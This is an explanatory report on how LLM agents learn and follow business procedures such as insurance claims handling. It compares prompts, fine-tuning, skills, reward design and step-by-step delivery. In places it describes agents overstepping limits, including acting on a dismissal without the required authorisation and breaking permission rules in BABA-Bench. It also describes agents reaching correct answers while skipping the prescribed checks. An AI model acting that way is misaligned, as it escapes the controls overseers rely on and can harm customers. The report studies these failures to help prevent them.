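A company's rules are much more complex than household tasks or shopping. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, report that business policies can reach about 50,000 tokens. They tested how well models could learn artificial policies whose difficulty they could adjust, with up to three levels of nested if-else rules. They kept a short identifier for the policy in the prompt to help the model recall it.

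A language model first sorted each policy into facts, rules of behaviour and conditions. It then wrote paraphrases, questions with answers, and practice cases for the harder conditions. The agent models trained on this material and then on up to 30,000 example runs with worked-out reasoning. This was training on examples, without rewards. The table shows the share of tasks completed with the largest set of runs:

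| Levels of nested rules | Qwen3-32B, policy in prompt | Qwen3-32B, policy trained in | Qwen2.5-32B, policy in prompt | Qwen2.5-32B, policy trained in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 80% | 7% | 99% |
| 2 | 62% | 57% | 4% | 90% |
| 3 | 53% | 47% | 1% | 85% |

Training greatly improved the older model, which could hardly follow the policy from its prompt. For the newer model, Qwen3-32B, training worked no better than the prompt, although it shortened the input by up to 97%. Surprisingly, Qwen3-32B performed well below the older model after the same training, possibly because the reasoning style in the example runs replaced one that had worked better for it.

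The trained Qwen3-32B was also worse at explaining the policy. With the policy in its prompt, it scored 76 out of 100 on questions about the rules. After training with 1,000 example runs it scored 59, and with 30,000 it scored 13, even though it was completing more tasks. An agent trained like this might correctly refuse a claim but give the customer the wrong reason.

On tau-bench, the customer service benchmark, the trained model completed 28.7% of tasks, compared with 27.0% when the policy was in the prompt. These percentages match 33 and 31 successes out of 115, a negligible difference. The researchers ran each experiment only once and simplified tau-bench so that the agent received the customer's whole request at the start.

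Training a policy into a model makes it harder to use a different one later. With a substitute policy in the prompt, the trained Qwen3-32B completed only 5% to 8% of the most difficult tasks, compared with 53% for the untrained model. When the substitute changed only some of the rules, the best result after training was 25%. An insurer that changes a rule therefore can't count on adding it to the prompt to correct a trained model until the insurer retrains it.

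Even returning the original instructions after on-policy distillation can lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested 14 combinations of models and tasks, including medical questions, text games and mathematics. Accuracy clearly fell in eight of them, including on questions the model had already answered correctly. This can happen because the usual training objective only covers replies written without the instructions. Wang and colleagues added a second term that penalises the model if its replies change when the instructions return, and fewer correct answers then became wrong in 12 of the 14 combinations. A company that keeps the old prompt as a precaution after training should test the model both with and without it.

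### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

Most of the rewards so far depend on whether the agent completed the task. *AgentLTL*, by Elkoussy and Perez, also rewards process adherence, using the same kind of rules that can block a tool call at run time. In temporal logic, "verify before paying" is

(¬pay) W verify.

The sign ¬ means "not", and W means "weak until". The formula forbids payment until verification has happened, and forbids it entirely if verification never happens. A run passes if it verifies and then pays, or if it refuses the claim without paying. It fails if it pays first. AgentLTL also has a ready-made rule called Before, which compares the first call to each tool and fails if either call is missing. An insurer that applied Before to every claim would therefore penalise correct refusals.

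Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

C = 1 − (weight of broken rules) / (weight of all rules).

The score gives partial credit, so a group of attempts can differ in reward even if none reaches the right answer. This score made up half of the training reward, while a quarter depended on the answer and a quarter on how closely the run matched a reference run.

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on 300 short tasks, which required calling arithmetic tools in a prescribed order, with branches and repetitions. During training, average compliance rose from 0.511 to 0.770, and the score for correct answers from 0.296 to 0.728. The results on held-out tasks were similar:

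| Test | Tasks | Compliance, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns, new values | 83 | 0.564 to 0.850 | 4.8% to 67.5% |
| Trained patterns, with extra calls | 100 | 0.619 to 0.769 | 12.0% to 46.0% |
| New patterns | 39 | 0.628 to 0.803 | 7.7% to 46.2% |
| New tool names | 39 | 0.647 to 0.772 | 23.1% to 61.5% |
| Full benchmark | 360 | 0.562 to 0.775 | 13.4% to 57.2% |

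The gains on new patterns and tool names suggest that the model learned more than fixed sequences of calls. On the full benchmark, it needed about 9 tool calls per task, down from about 50. These gains came from a rank-8 LoRA, which weakens the i14 group's claim that procedures need more capacity than LoRA provides. However, the tasks were much shorter than an insurance conversation, and a program scored them.

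After training, the model still got every answer wrong on nested loops that also contained branches. In claims handling, this would mean checking every document for every damaged item, with different follow-up steps depending on each result. The training tasks contained only simpler patterns. Elkoussy and Perez also note that the model can't learn from the compliance score if it can't complete even part of the procedure. They suggest breaking such tasks into smaller parts and rewarding each one.

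The experiment didn't include a model rewarded only for the answer, so it can't show how much the compliance score contributed. GRPO's advantage calculation gives some idea of what such a model would learn. Suppose the agent opens the policy in half of its attempts at a theft claim and otherwise just pays. If the policy is valid, all the attempts succeed, so the agent learns nothing about whether to open it. The rewards differ only if the policy has lapsed, because paying without checking is then the wrong decision. An insurer that rewards only correct decisions therefore needs plenty of training cases in which skipping a step leads to the wrong decision.

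Some steps, such as recording the reason for a payment or getting a second signature on a valid claim, never change the decision, so a reward for the right answer gives the agent no reason to take them. Such a reward can also reinforce answering from memory. Elkoussy and Perez asked models where to find functions in public software projects and gave them tools to search the files. With the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in 49.7% of runs, but by a strict, simple test, the tool results in none of these runs contained everything the answer named. A reward for correct answers would have counted all of these runs as successes. Part of the model's accuracy probably came from having seen popular projects in training, since models did worse on less popular ones.

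The missing-skill references show the same limit in an actual training run. When Liu, He and colleagues continued training the affected models with rewards for success alone, the models succeeded more often, but 69% to 86% of the references remained. Plain GRPO that started from the untrained model produced none. A reward for success doesn't depend on whether the guide an agent cites exists, so the earlier fine-tuning largely determined how often such references appeared.

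Adding compliance to the reward doesn't make every step compulsory. In Elkoussy and Perez's formula, breaking rules that make up a tenth of the total weight lowers the reward by 0.05 points through the compliance score, while a wrong answer in the right format lowers it by 0.225. An agent could therefore pay the right amount without verifying the claim and still earn a high reward. If the insurer can never accept that, it should give such runs no reward and also keep the check in the payment tool.

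## When a case does not fit the procedure

Sooner or later a claim contains something that nobody put into the procedure or the training data. Such surprises come in four kinds, and an agent that copes with one may fail at another:

| Kind of novelty | Example in the claims routine | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual input on a known branch | The police report is a photo of a handwritten page in Portuguese | Recognise the required document and carry on |
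| A case with no branch | The stolen car turns up after the settlement offer | Notice that no listed step applies, and stop or escalate |
| A changed rule | Theft claims now have to wait 30 days before settlement | Follow the new rule instead of the old one |
| Changed tools or surroundings | The policy database now returns amounts in cents, not dollars | Read the tool's current description and adjust |

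### A stolen car turns up after the offer

In an invented case, an insurer has offered a customer $18,000 for her stolen car. Before she accepts, she writes that the police have found it with a damaged door, and asks what happens now. An experienced handler would put the offer on hold, have the car inspected and probably treat the case as a damage claim. The claims routine has no branch for a recovered car. Step 4 leads to payment if the customer accepts and repeats if she makes a counter-offer, and only step 3 leads to escalation.

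| | Whole routine in the prompt | Orchestrator | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | All five steps and the conversation | The instructions for step 4 and the conversation | A one-line prompt and the conversation |
| What could help it | It can see that escalation exists | The software knows that no payment has gone out | General knowledge from its original training |
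| Where it is likely to fail | It makes a decision that it has no authority to make | It has to choose between "accepted" and "counter-offer" | It carries on towards payment, as its training conversations did |

The prompted agent probably has the best chance, because it can work out that an unclear case should go to a senior colleague even though step 4 doesn't mention one. But it may recognise the right option and still not take it. In the HANDBOOK.md dismissal task, GPT-5.5 looked for the required authorisation, found none and went ahead anyway. Here, an agent might withdraw the offer on its own authority, or treat the message as a counter-offer and propose a lower sum.

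The orchestrated agent may write a sensible reply, since the model reads the customer's message, but the routing call then has to pick one of two wrong branches. If the customer adds that she was happy with the amount, "accepted" is the closest match, and the software pays for the car even though its owner has it back. An engineer can at least predict this failure before launch by checking, at each decision hub in the flowchart, what happens if none of the conditions holds.

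The fine-tuned model has the same gap as the flowchart. If its training conversations all followed the claims routine, none of them included a stolen car that was recovered. The model may congratulate the customer, say it has updated the file and proceed to payment.

These are predictions based on how the three designs work. No published study has tested all three on a case like this, so the evidence on each design is indirect.

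### How skills steer an agent, and when they mislead it

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, studied how a skill changes an agent's behaviour. They ran the same command-line tasks with no help, with cleaned-up records of earlier runs ("workflow memory"), and with a skill that a model had distilled from those records. In 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with a skill, 59.1% with no help and 55.9% with workflow memory.

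Skills beat workflow memory by 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.4). Both came from the same earlier runs, so condensing the experience seems to have helped. The 2.8-point advantage of skills over no help could be due to chance (interval −2.3 to 8.0). The comparisons cover only 88 tasks, each used six times with skills from different mixes of runs. The same unaided run of each task seems to have been used all six times, so the unaided figure of 59.1% rests on 88 runs and could be off by about ten points. Across all runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the gain is larger, from 55% without a skill to 66% with one.

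According to a language model's labels of the runs, 65.7% of skills worked mainly by giving the agent a usable order of steps and checks, and only 4.5% by supplying knowledge it lacked. In one task, the agent had to speed up a web shop's checkout, which needed a user record, some settings and a profile that depended on the user record. The agent with workflow memory waited for both the user record and the settings before requesting the profile, and missed the time limit. The agent that passed followed the skill's advice to start each request as soon as the information it depended on was available.

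The figure for missing knowledge is probably low because these skills came from the agent's own runs, which contain little that the agent couldn't find out itself. A hydrologist, by contrast, can name a statistical distribution that the agent would never have tried. The labels are approximate, because the judge credited a skill for success in 10.4% of the runs that had received no skill.

Skills mostly prevented routine slips. Software setup failures fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, and answers in the wrong format fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Reasoning errors barely changed, from 8.3% without a skill to 7.4% with one. That is discouraging for the found car, where the hard part is rethinking the case.

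In 10.0% of runs with a skill, the agent misapplied or ignored it. Jiang and colleagues describe agents that followed the steps mechanically, overlooked a condition or carried over an assumption that no longer held. Skills could also be harmful when the experience behind them was bad:

| Tasks completed | No skill | Skill from five successful runs | Skill from five failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
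| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4% | 75.5% | 51.6% |
| Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8% | 72.5% | 45.0% |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench Pro | 53.9% | 74.5% | 43.0% |
| Gemini, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemini, SkillsBench | 47.6% | 74.3% | 41.0% |
| Gemini, Terminal-Bench Pro | 56.2% | 66.9% | 46.2% |

In all six rows, the agent did worse with a skill based only on failed runs than with no skill. This is the closest the study comes to an unforeseen case, because the agent received a procedure that had never led to a solution. The large gains in the middle column come from skills based on solved runs of the same tasks, so they are weak evidence about new tasks.

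The model that writes the skill also needs labels showing which runs failed. When Gemini wrote skills from three successful runs and two failed ones, the skills led to success in 74.6% of test runs on Terminal-Bench 2 if the source runs were labeled and 40.0% if they weren't. An insurer that has a model draft a skill from old claims files should mark the files in which the decision was wrong.

An agent without the right skill might still complete a task by drawing on a related one. When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of available skills from 5 to 100, the share of opened skills that were right for the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but the success rate hardly changed (36.4% and 39.3%). They suggest that related skills gave partial help. However, the right skill was always available and agents often opened it along with others, so the test doesn't show how well agents would do without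 it.

### When the tools already correct the agent

Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Don't Help*, argue that skills add little when an agent's tools give it clear and immediate feedback. They re-analysed 180 runs in which an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 computer security exercises. The agent had one of four amounts of written guidance, ranging from 591 to 36,001 tokens. It succeeded in 35 of 45 runs with the least guidance and 39 of 45 with the most. This difference of 8.9 percentage points was not significant (p = 0.71 across all four amounts).

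They attribute this to the tools, which returned precise, structured results within seconds. When an agent took a wrong step, the results showed the error immediately and the agent corrected it, so it had less need for a written procedure. The study didn't vary the quality of the feedback, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

The sample is also too small to show that skills don't help. The 95% interval runs from −6.8 to 24.6 points, which rules out only a very large benefit or a moderate harm. The average gain in SkillsBench lies well inside it. Chacko and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that an agent that already succeeds 78% of the time has little room to improve. The result looks quite good for skills when measured by the reduction in failures, which fell from ten to six. That 40% drop is larger than the average proportional drop in SkillsBench.

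If the hypothesis is right, an insurer could handle some surprises through its tools. A payment tool that checks the police database and returns "vehicle recovered" would alert any of the three agents that the car had been found, but one that accepts every valid amount would not.

### Trained in one environment, tested in another

Researchers have tested more directly how trained agents handle unfamiliar situations. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. The environments were the online shop WebShop, the household game ALFWorld, a search task, a crafting game called TextCraft and a grid world called BabyAI.

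Training transferred well to harder tasks in the same environment. After the 7-billion-parameter model practised only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. The benefit was small in new environments: the model gained 41 points on average in the environment it had trained in and 3.4 points in the others.

The results behind the average differ widely. Training on search raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, because the agent had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training on BabyAI lowered the score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent had come to depend on the list.

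Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, ran a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and found that training usually did harm elsewhere. Scores fell in 16 of 18 comparisons between the starting model and the trained one in an environment it hadn't practised in. Two of the pairings also appear in the other study:

| Training and test environment | Qwen2.5-7B, before and after | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after |
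|---|---|---|
| Trained in ALFWorld, tested in WebShop | 28.6 to 34.3 | 34.4 to 15.2 |
| Trained in WebShop, tested in ALFWorld | 26.6 to 24.1 | 25.8 to 10.8 |

The models' different starting points may explain part of the disagreement. Llama could hardly do WebShop tasks at first, so Liu and colleagues gave it a short round of WebShop training before the experiment. Its score may therefore have dropped to 15.2 because it lost a recently learned skill, while Qwen had nothing comparable to lose. This can't explain the drop in ALFWorld, and the choice of model probably matters too.

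For an insurer's agent, handling a new type of claim is more like a harder task in the same environment, where training did well, than like a switch from claims to household chores. But how similar it is to such a task is hard to judge in advance. Liu and colleagues found that superficial similarity was a poor guide to transfer. Training on Sokoban, an abstract box-pushing puzzle, preserved more ability in a simulated science laboratory than training on the realistic household game did.

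### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

Fine-tuning on examples seems more fragile than reinforcement learning, although the gap depends on the data. *MEM1* (2025) compares the two on an agent that answers several questions in one run. The reward-trained version practised with two questions at a time, and the fine-tuned version with one, two and three. The table gives the average number of correct answers:

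| Questions in the run | Trained with rewards | Fine-tuned on examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 1.63 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 1.87 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 1.90 | 0.00 |

The fine-tuned agent's performance collapsed when it was given six questions, twice as many as in training. The other agent did better, but its accuracy fell from 35% in runs like those it had trained on to 12% in the longest runs.

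Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B on example runs and another with GRPO, using 6,050 artificial tasks such as finding places and doing calculations. Both versions became nearly perfect at these tasks. The researchers then changed the conditions in 880 test tasks by renaming tools, reversing the order in which the agent had to call them, or keeping a tool's familiar name but changing its description to forbid its use. In one test, a tool that used to multiply by 0.5 now multiplied by 0.1.

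Both versions got worse, but in different ways. The fine-tuned agent relied on the tool names and sequences it had memorised. The agent trained with rewards was better at working from descriptions, but often failed to notice when a task had no solution. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which depended on reaching an answer. This second weakness is the dangerous one for the found car, because rewarding an agent for completing claims does little to teach it when to stop.

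Other researchers dispute that fine-tuning is fragile by nature. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) and *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) both report that fine-tuning can generalise as well as reinforcement learning if the examples are suitable, and the second adds that there must be enough of them. This fits the *MEM1* result, where the fine-tuned agent had seen only short runs. An insurer that fine-tunes an agent only on claims that follow the main routes should therefore expect it to have trouble with other claims.

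### Old habits and new instructions

A changed rule or tool requires the agent to drop something it has learned. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, tested this by changing only the names of the actions available to an agent. They kept the tasks and described every action in the prompt. Results for ALFWorld show the same models before and after fine-tuning on example runs:

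| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, before | 50.5 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, after | 55.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma3-12B, before | 22.5 | 25.0 | 27.0 |
| Gemma3-12B, after | 46.0 | 31.5 | 13.0 |

Fine-tuning improved all three models when actions had their original names, but made all three worse when the names were meaningless. An older fine-tuned model, AgentLM-14B, fell from 61.2 on WebShop to 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with meaningless names. Some trained agents kept calling actions by their old names, which no longer existed. However, many fine-tuned agents still did better than their untrained versions after the names changed. GPT-5-mini, which did not have this training, also failed on WebShop when the names were meaningless.

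An agent can also pick up an outdated habit from its own past tool calls. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes a service whose interface changed in one detail, such as a field name, without notice. The success rate of agents that had used the service before the change fell to 23%, while agents new to it mostly succeeded. The experienced agents received the new tool definition with the next request but reused the old form of the call. An insurer that lets its agent store successful calls for reuse should delete them whenever the tool changes.

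General training can create similar habits in ordinary conversation. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that call for the opposite of what models usually learn to do. In some, the model has to write code without comments. In others, the instructions change partway through, or the question contains a flaw that the model should point out. In one flawed question, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to choose their total output over 20 days from 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. The correct answer, 1,520, is not among the options.

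| Score on the English questions | All types | Flawed questions | Instructions that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high reasoning | 75.7 | 56.7 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 73.7 | 60.0 | 78.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 67.2 | 29.6 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 54.2 | 5.9 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 40.3 | 34.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 49.2 | 11.1 | 60.5 |
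| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 30.4 | 27.0 | 39.5 |

The television question resembles the orchestrator's problem with the found car, where both branches are wrong. Most models did worse on such questions than on changed instructions. The overall scores support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning improves performance, but on flawed questions both Qwen models did much worse with reasoning than without it, in both Chinese and English. An organisation shouldn't assume that a higher reasoning setting will make its agent more likely to report that no branch fits.

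The benchmark tests 2025 models on chat questions, so newer agents may do better. It also doesn't compare models before and after they acquired a habit, so the link to training is an inference. The action-name experiment is stronger evidence on that point.

### Whether procedures are brittle and training generalises

People who favour training often argue that written procedures break when something unexpected happens, while a trained model can adapt. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

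1. A written procedure contains only the cases that its author foresaw.
2. An agent working from it will therefore fail in other cases.
3. Training teaches the model the expertise behind the steps, so it can handle cases it never practised.

A written procedure covers only foreseen cases, and so does training data generated from a flowchart. Records of real work can also include cases nobody foresaw. A few thousand old theft claims, for example, would probably include some recovered cars, even if no handler thought to mention them. This is an advantage of learning from past cases, although the insurer could also search those files for missing branches and add them to the procedure.

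When a case doesn't fit the procedure, whether the agent fails depends on how it receives the procedure. An orchestrator without a suitable branch has to make a wrong choice. A model with the whole procedure in its prompt can still use its general abilities and depart from the text where it doesn't fit. Bad guidance can still lower performance. The skills based on failed runs lowered it by about seven points on average across the six tests, though the agent kept most of its ability.

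The argument is backwards when rules change. An insurer can edit a prompt in minutes, and the agent receives the new rule on its next call. In the earlier experiment with artificial policies, a model followed a substitute policy in its prompt far better before it was trained on the original policy than after.

The premise about training holds best for new cases of a familiar kind. The WebShop agents handled harder requests than they had practised on, and AgentLTL's model improved on unfamiliar patterns of tool calls. When training in one environment was applied to another, the average effect ranged from a small gain to a clear loss, and a new set of action names could eliminate the benefit. Training can teach more than fixed steps, but an insurer can't count on it to teach the judgement that the found car requires.

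### Giving a written procedure a way out

The simplest remedy is to add an exit to every step. In the claims routine, step 4 could end with "Anything else: make no payment and go to step 5". An orchestrator needs the same exit, added as an extra branch at each decision hub. The results on flawed questions suggest that models often won't say on their own that the right option is missing, so it makes sense to give them an explicit exit. None of the studies here measures how much this helps.

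Giving the agent a way out of the procedure also creates work. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims don't fit the routine. If the agent escalates 80% of those and wrongly escalates 5% of the rest, senior staff receive 65 claims, of which only 16 needed their attention. The insurer should measure both rates on old claims before launch, because staff who mostly see ordinary claims may stop reading them carefully.

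Procedure writers can also state a rule's purpose. "The settlement compensates for a loss, so confirm before paying that the loss still exists" would cover both the found car and a phone reported stolen that turns up in a coat pocket. This too is untested, and an agent that knows a rule's purpose may use it to justify breaking the rule. One safeguard is to let the agent use the purpose as a reason to stop or escalate, but never as a reason to pay.

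Describing when a procedure applies helps, but it is not enough. Jiang and colleagues had their skills written to a template with sections for when to use the skill, what must be true beforehand and what to do after a failure, including an instruction to stop and inspect the latest output. Agents still misapplied or ignored the skill in a tenth of runs, which is another reason to build testable conditions into the tools.

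### Varying what the agent practises

The best-supported remedy for trained agents is more varied training. Xi and colleagues trained agents in several environments, either one after another or mixed together, and found that the agents learned new environments with little loss of performance in old ones. The 7B model, trained on WebShop and then TextCraft, scored 86.3 on WebShop, compared with 86.5 before the TextCraft training.

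Small changes to the training material can help too. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent saw during training. Scores in other environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, and the average change across all 15 was a gain of 2.8 points. They also found that letting the agent reason step by step during training preserved more of its ability in other environments. Starting with a round of fine-tuning protected the model's ability in the environments included in that round, but made it more likely to lose ability in one that was left out.

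To prepare agents for new tool names, *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) pairs each training interface with an altered copy in which only the descriptions identify the right tool. It reports that this helps fine-tuned agents cope with renamed actions. Lv and colleagues similarly add altered names and faulty tool results to their training examples. An insurer could vary names in the same way by renaming its policy look-up tool in half of the example claims.

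None of this teaches an agent to stop when the procedure has no branch for a case, unless the examples include such cases. The insurer could write conversations in which a missing car is found, a customer dies or two people claim the same policy, and the agent passes the file on. With reinforcement learning, the insurer has to reward justified escalation as a success. To find out whether the agent has learned to escalate unfamiliar cases in general, the insurer can keep one type of surprise, such as recovered cars, out of training and use it only for testing. If the agent escalates duplicate claims, which were in its training, but pays for a recovered car, it has only learned to escalate the kinds of cases it was trained on.

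## Inspecting the procedure and checking the run

An insurer's compliance officer needs to know what a claims agent is supposed to do and what it did on a particular claim. If the procedure is in a prompt or a skill file, she can read the steps. But reading them doesn't show whether the agent opened the policy before it paid for a stolen car. For that she needs a record of the run, preferably one the agent didn't write. If the procedure is in the model's weights, she has no steps to read and has to rely on tests, comparisons with the model before training, and any reasoning the model writes down.

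### Making written rules checkable

A step such as "check the coverage" is easy to read but hard to audit, because two people could disagree about whether the agent did it. Internet engineers have had a convention for this since 1997. A standards document called RFC 2119 reserves MUST for absolute requirements, SHOULD for recommendations and MAY for options. In that style, step 3 of the claims routine could look like this:

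```
3. Coverage
   - You MUST call open_policy(policy_number) before making any offer.
   - You MUST refuse the claim if the policy ended before the date of loss.
   - You SHOULD name the relevant clause in the refusal letter.
   - You MAY ask the customer for her copy of the policy.
```

An auditor can now tell a violation from a poor choice, and can check the first line against the log of tool calls.

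In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) measured how such a rewrite affects an agent's results. They gave DeepSeek V3.2 the industrial procedures from Amazon's SOP-Bench in four forms. They counted a correct answer as grounded if the agent also called at least half of the tools the task was expected to need.

| Form of the procedure | Correct answers | Correct and grounded |
|---|---|---|
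| Original text in the prompt | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| Original text plus a list of tools | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| MUST/SHOULD version in the prompt | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| MUST/SHOULD version, one step at a time | 78.0% | 77.8% |

The rewrite raised accuracy by almost 22 points, but Schabert and Peters found in early experiments that adding keywords alone made almost no difference. The version that worked also matched each step to an exact tool and its parameters, stated the thresholds for each decision and covered unusual cases. However, the share of correct answers that were ungrounded rose from 0.3% to 5.1%, because the more precise text let the model infer some answers without calling the tools.

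The grammar of a rule can matter too. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one rule to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks. It required the agent to put a marker comment in every Python function it wrote or changed. The content was the same each time and only the wording varied. A run complied only if every affected function had the marker:

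| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ("Add the comment…") | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| Conditional ("If you add or modify…") | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Prohibition ("Never add or modify…") | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The conditional wording did worse than both direct versions with the first three models, and the fourth hardly ever complied. Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence per style, so the difference may be due to those sentences rather than the styles. Still, the result matters to an insurer, because a lawyer might naturally write the rule as "never pay before opening the policy." "Open the policy on every claim" may work better, and the officer can check it just as easily.

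A neutral statement of a rule can also fail where a command works. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as purchasing agents choosing between cheap suppliers and certified ones that cost nearly twice as much. When the prompt said that state regulation required certified suppliers, ten models complied every time. When it said only that the state had enacted an environmental regulation covering such purchases, compliance ranged from 19% to 100%. However, the neutral sentence, as printed in the paper, doesn't mention certified suppliers, so it also gave the models less information. Neither study compared MUST with SHOULD directly.

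### Correct answers without the prescribed steps

A readable procedure doesn't guarantee a proper run. The clearest evidence is from SOP-Bench's know-your-business task, in which an agent verifies a corporate customer. Schabert and Peters put the rewritten procedure in the prompts of four models. Depending on the model, 31% to 49% of correct answers were ungrounded, meaning the agent had made fewer than half of the prescribed tool calls. The figure was 48% for Kimi K2.5, the strongest of the four. The paper's introduction describes ungrounded answers as reached without any prescribed tool calls, which is narrower than its definition.

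Another task, a warehouse inspection, shows how such a shortcut can raise an agent's accuracy. The agent had to call a tool to check whether a barcode matched. The tool was faulty and disagreed with the answer key in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that followed the procedure faithfully could score at most 58.7%. DeepSeek scored 45% when it received one step at a time. With the whole procedure in its prompt, it scored 57%, because it ignored the tool and read the barcode result from a column in the input data. Schabert and Peters dropped this task from their main results.

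Newer models also break rules while reaching the right result. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents act on behalf of patients, and 921 of 1,974 runs achieved every required outcome. Of these, 254 broke at least one rule. The agent lacked a necessary permission in 164 of them, acted or sent a message without evidence in 126, and did something forbidden in 88, with some runs in more than one group. Claude Opus 5 achieved all the outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but broke a rule in 36% of those. Among runs that achieved every outcome, 11% broke a rule on easy cases and 45% on hard ones.

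Some broken rules are more serious than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench and found that agents had often written to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the rules forbid. This happened in 128 of 140 Claude runs. It doesn't necessarily change the result, and neither does skipping an identity check, but an insurer would care much more about the skipped check. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a correct result reached through a serious violation a "corrupt success". It also warns that agents may ask some groups of customers for more proof than others. An officer who reads claims one at a time could miss this, because each extra request may look reasonable. She would need to compare the steps taken across many similar claims.

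### Releasing one step at a time

Schabert and Peters's remedy is to keep the procedure on a server that gives the agent one step at a time. The server communicates through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. In the claims routine, a run would go like this:

1. The agent calls a tool named `run_sop`, and the server returns only the instruction to identify the claim type.
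2. The agent does so and returns a structured record, such as "motor, theft, based on the customer's message".
3. The server stores the record and releases the instruction to check the documents.
4. The cycle continues until the last step.

The agent can't read later steps before it reaches them. Unlike an orchestrator, this server doesn't use a tool's result to choose the next step. Schabert and Peters leave that to future work, so any branching happens inside a step. The officer knows the order of the steps before the run and gets a record of each one afterwards.

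The main experiment compared this design with the same rewritten text in the prompt, on 13 SOP-Bench procedures with four models whose weights are public, for a total of 15,475 runs. The table leaves out video annotation, which has so many branches that the adherence measure doesn't work. The figures go from the whole procedure in the prompt to one step at a time:

| Model | Runs with at least half the expected tools | Correct and grounded | Change in all correct answers |
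|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% to 95% | 61.0% to 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% to 97% | 78.6% to 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% to 99% | 84.8% to 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% to 99% | 85.5% to 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Ungrounded answers fell from between 2.1% and 4.5% of all runs to 0.2% or 0.3%, but the three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of overall accuracy, too much to be due to chance. The small Ministral model had 6.5 points more grounded answers, while its overall accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. About two-thirds of its gain in grounded answers therefore came from doing the steps behind answers it already got right.

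The know-your-business task shows both effects. With the procedure in the prompt, the four models gave 259 correct answers in 360 runs, but 112 of those were ungrounded. When they were given one step at a time, they gave 178 correct answers, of which three were ungrounded. Correct answers backed by a proper check rose from 147 to 175, but a test of accuracy alone would show a large decline.

Some of the lost accuracy came from procedures in which the agent has to look ahead. Grounded accuracy fell by an average of 21.6 points on video classification and by 14 points on one of two versions of a referral-abuse detection task. An agent that can't see the later categories may settle too early on one that seems to fit. Step-by-step delivery also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, and Kimi's average run took 81 seconds instead of 37.

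### Whether runs follow the same path

An agent may make all the required checks but in a different order each time, which makes its work harder to supervise. Schabert and Peters measure path consistency as the share of runs that follow the most common sequence of tool calls, counting only runs that use at least half the expected tools. If 70 of 100 theft claims go from documents to policy to payment, path consistency is 70%.

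It rose from 65% to 78% for DeepSeek and from 70% to 77% for GLM. The gains of four or five points for Kimi and Ministral could be due to chance. With the server, GLM went from six distinct paths to one when classifying dangerous goods. Ministral followed the procedure more often with the server but no more predictably, since it used more distinct paths than without it, including 85 on the video task.

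Low consistency can be appropriate. It stayed low with both designs on customer service tasks, where different complaints properly lead to different checks. An insurer should therefore compare claims of the same type, such as theft claims with complete documents, because an unusual path among them is more likely to be a mistake.

### How solid the adherence figures are

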